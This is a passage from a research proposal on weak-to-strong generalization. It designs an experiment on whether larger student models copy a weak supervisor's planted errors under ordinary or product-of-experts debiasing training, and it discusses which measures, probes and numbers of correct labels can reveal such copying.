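1. The student, using four sizes from one model family. Two sizes would be too few, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* found that the gain over the supervisor does not rise steadily with student size.
2. The training, which is either ordinary or PoE with one of three bias-only models: a word count, a small network that reads the text, or a large network that may also be able to judge the truth.
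3. The number of labels: 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

This gives 48 conditions or, with five random seeds per condition, 240 training runs. The repetition is necessary because accuracy can vary widely between runs. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) trained the same BERT model five times without debiasing, and its accuracy on one set of misleading sentence pairs had a standard deviation of 19 points.

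The researchers should train the bias-only models on separate examples and then freeze them, so that the models can't seem more capable by memorizing labels. They should also train each student directly to detect each feature, because the experiment is a valid test only if large students can detect the birth-date feature and small ones can't.

A model may use some features more readily than others, even when they are equally common and equally detectable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. The feature was extra punctuation, a change of tense, or a note that a character agreed with that solution. They tried to get an eight-billion-parameter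 Llama model to identify the right solution without giving it correct labels for the task. Accuracy fell most for the features that were most salient to the model. The proposed experiment should therefore use several features of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually salient feature.

Each student size needs two comparison students. One trains on correct labels and shows which errors a student would make anyway. The other trains on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, and shows how much wrong labels hurt when nothing in the input predicts which labels are wrong.

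### What the three arguments predict

The main measure is the error imitation rate, calculated separately for each feature. The table shows, for each argument, how this rate should change as students grow if that argument is right.

| Training | Feature behind the error | Missed errors pass to strong students | Strong students copy fewer errors | A more capable bias-only model closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
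| Ordinary | Length | High at every size | Falls | High at every size |
| Ordinary | Pronoun | Rises once students can detect it | Low or falling | Rises once students can detect it |
| Ordinary | Birth date | Rises in the largest students | Low at every size | Rises in the largest students |
| PoE, any bias-only model | Length | Low at every size | Low at every size | Low at every size |
| PoE, word count | Pronoun, birth date | Rises as in ordinary training | Low or falling | Rises as in ordinary training |
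| PoE, small network | Pronoun | Low only if correct judgments are lost too | Low or falling | Low at every size, with correct judgments intact |
| PoE, small network | Birth date | Rises in the largest students | Low at every size | Rises in the largest students |
| PoE, large network | Pronoun, birth date | Low only if correct judgments are lost too | Low or falling | Low at every size, with correct judgments intact |

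The most informative comparison is how often students of different sizes imitate the supervisor's pronoun and birth-date errors when the bias-only model sees only the word count. If imitation rises with student size, stronger students are learning the errors that the bias-only model misses, whereas a fall would mean they are less prone to copying them.

The researchers can then enlarge the bias-only model to test whether it can learn the remaining errors before it learns the correct answers. They also need to measure the student's accuracy on items the supervisor labelled correctly. A drop in that accuracy would mean that debiasing had removed valid knowledge along with the errors.

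Differences in the number of labels could explain why results conflict. If pretraining protects large students only because training stops early, they should copy few errors with 1,000 labels and many with 100,000. If they still copy few with 100,000, the protection lasts longer. More labels should have little effect on how often students copy the errors that the bias-only model predicts well.

### How common measures can mislead

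The design is simple enough that we can calculate the result on each measure if strong students do learn the missed errors. Suppose that every student can tell true answers from false ones and fits the labels as well as its abilities allow. The small student detects only length, the medium one also detects the pronoun feature, and the large one detects all three features. The bias-only model uses only the word count, so it predicts approval for 90% of long answers and 70% of the rest.

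For a long false answer, the large student learns approval odds of 4 to 1 in ordinary training. PoE training divides these by the bias-only model's odds of 9, which leaves 4/9, so the student rejects the answer. For a false answer with the pronoun feature, the bias-only model's odds are 7/3. Dividing 4 by 7/3 leaves 12/7, so the student still approves the answer.

| Student and training | Errors copied | Accuracy | Agreement with supervisor | Similarity corrected for accuracy | Loss correlation with bias-only model |
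|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | Length | 90% | 82% | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Small, PoE | None | 100% | 76% | 0 | 0.96 |
| Medium, ordinary | Length, pronoun | 80% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Medium, PoE | Pronoun | 90% | 82% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Large, ordinary | All three | 70% | 94% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Large, PoE | Pronoun, birth date | 80% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.47 |

PoE training adds ten points of accuracy at every student size, so a plot of the gain against size would be flat. But it removes all of the small student's copied errors and only a third of the large student's.

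Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors remain. The medium student after ordinary training and the large student after PoE training are both 80% accurate, but one copies length errors and the other copies birth-date errors. They also have the same agreement with the supervisor and the same corrected similarity. Their loss correlations differ, but of these measures, only the error imitation rate for each feature shows which errors each student copies.

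Agreement with the supervisor has another weakness, because it falls both when a student corrects the supervisor's errors and when it makes new ones. After PoE training, the small student is always right, so it agrees with the supervisor on the 76% of items that the supervisor gets right. A student that repeated every supervisor error and made as many new ones would also agree on 76% of items, but be right on only 52%.

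The same problem affects agreement with the bias-only model, which Mathew used to measure success. Less agreement is not always better, because a perfect student would still agree with the bias-only model whenever that model is right. The bias-only model was right 45.8% or 57.7% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. After debiasing, agreement fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, which is below both figures.

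Goel and colleagues explain why similarity needs a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected overlap. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

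$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely. For the large student after PoE training, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.656, so $\kappa$ is 0.65.

Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its predicted probabilities. CAPA therefore counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie. On two-option questions where only each model's top answer is available, CAPA equals error consistency.

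The correction doesn't separate copying from shared difficulty, so the test still needs the comparison student trained on correct labels. Goel and colleagues linked lower similarity to larger gains, but that link depends partly on accuracy. The correlation between the gain and the similarity before training was −0.85, and it shrank to −0.35 after they adjusted for the accuracy difference between supervisor and student.

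They also show how useful a student trained on correct labels can be. On items that this student got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore repeated about 28% of the supervisor's errors that the same model avoided when trained on correct labels.

Sanh and colleagues used another measure, the correlation between the bias-only model's loss on each example and the student's. PoE training reduced this correlation, which they took as evidence that the student relied less on the bias. But the correlation can't reveal a supervisor error that the bias-only model misses, and it doesn't reflect the size of the losses. In the table, the correlation is 0.96 for a student that makes no mistakes and 0.47 for one that makes many. The perfect student is slightly less confident on the examples that the bias-only model gets badly wrong,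 and even small differences in confidence can produce a high correlation.

### Whether debiased students still encode the bias

A student that stops copying an error may still represent the feature that causes it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this by training linear probes on the internal representations of BERT models. One probe predicted whether every word of a hypothesis also appeared in the premise. They used "compression" to measure how easily the probe could extract this information. Compression is the factor by which the probe shortens a message stating which pairs have the feature. The table shows the results for MNLI, with accuracy in per cent on HANS pairs where shared words mislead.

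| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| PoE, small frozen network | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| PoE, hand-built features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| PoE, small network trained jointly | 4.2 | 73.1 |

Debiasing made the students' answers less biased but made the bias easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, models' improvement on misleading examples correlated positively with how easily the bias could be extracted. The correlation was negative for negation words in MNLI, and each correlation covers only six to eight models. On SNLI, a few debiased models improved without the bias becoming easier to extract. But when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method step by step, the bias became easier to extract each time, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of which methods they compared.

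They note that encoding a bias is not necessarily bad, since a model may need to recognize negation to reason about it correctly. A probe can't show whether the student uses a bias it encodes, so probing can't replace measuring the error imitation rate.

Probes could still help explain a low imitation rate in the proposed experiment. If a large student with a low rate encodes the birth-date feature, it had the information to copy the error but didn't, as the argument from pretraining predicts. If a probe can't find the feature, the student may have been unable to copy the error. Mendelson and Belinkov used BERT models of one size, so it is unknown whether larger debiased students encode biases more accessibly than smaller ones.

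### Why some correct labels are necessary

The proposed experiment has the correct answers because its designers plant the errors. A developer with only a weak supervisor's labels can't calculate an error imitation rate, and more unlabelled data won't solve this. Li and Cai point out that the labels alone don't show how much of them is the truth $f$ and how much is the supervisor's error $e$. For any pattern $h$,

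$$f + e = (f + h) + (e - h).$$

Every label would stay the same if $h$ were part of the truth instead of part of the supervisor's error. For example, suppose the long answers that the supervisor wrongly approved were actually true. The bias-only model and every trained student would also stay the same, but PoE training would be removing valid evidence.

Li and Cai give an example in which this ambiguity reverses the best decision. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. There are two supervisors, whose labels are

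$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The truth is either $\tfrac12u + v$ or its negative. Both fit the supervisors' labels, and the students trained on those labels are the same in both cases.

| | Truth is $\tfrac12u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Average squared error of a student trained on its labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
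| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels hurts in one case and helps in the other. Without correct labels, no procedure can guarantee telling the two cases apart better than a coin toss would. In each case, the best mixture of the two supervisors gives a student error of 2, and the weights that are best for the other case give 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both cases, which is 0.25 above the best. Li and Cai prove that no procedure without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected excess error.

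The number of correct labels a developer needs depends on the decision. To determine whether training a student on a supervisor's labels beats using the supervisor directly, the number grows with the noise in the correct labels and with the inverse square of the margin between the two options, so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. Making more comparisons doesn't have to require more labels if they all depend on the same missing information. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 such comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

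To choose how heavily to weight several supervisors, the expected excess error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of correct labels. The quantity $d$ measures how many of the differences between the candidate students remain unresolved by what is already known about how the supervisors were trained. It is at most the number of supervisors minus one, and it doesn't depend on how many features the student can represent. Among the linear students that the theory covers, a larger one therefore doesn't automatically require more correct labels.

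Finding rare errors can take many labels, regardless of the student's size. If a feature occurs in one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 correctly labeled inputs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Li and Cai show that when the truth can take extreme values on such inputs, labeling inputs at random can leave a large error undetected.

Measuring imitation directly also takes many labels. To estimate the error imitation rate for one type of supervisor error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs up to about 384 errors of that type. If the type occurs on 8% of items, the developer needs correct labels for about 4,800 random items to find that many.

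With that many correct labels, a developer might do better to train on them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways to spend a labelling budget when a weak label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 student on weak labels, then on correct ones. Buying only weak labels was best with a budget worth 64 correct labels or fewer, a mixture was best between 256 and 512, and buying only correct labels was best from 1,024 upwards.

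Larger students appeared to need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but did not do so reliably for the eight-billion-parameter version. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. The proposed experiment should therefore also include students of each size trained only on a few hundred correct labels. If the largest of these students do well, PoE training could become less useful as students grow, even if it removes just as much error.
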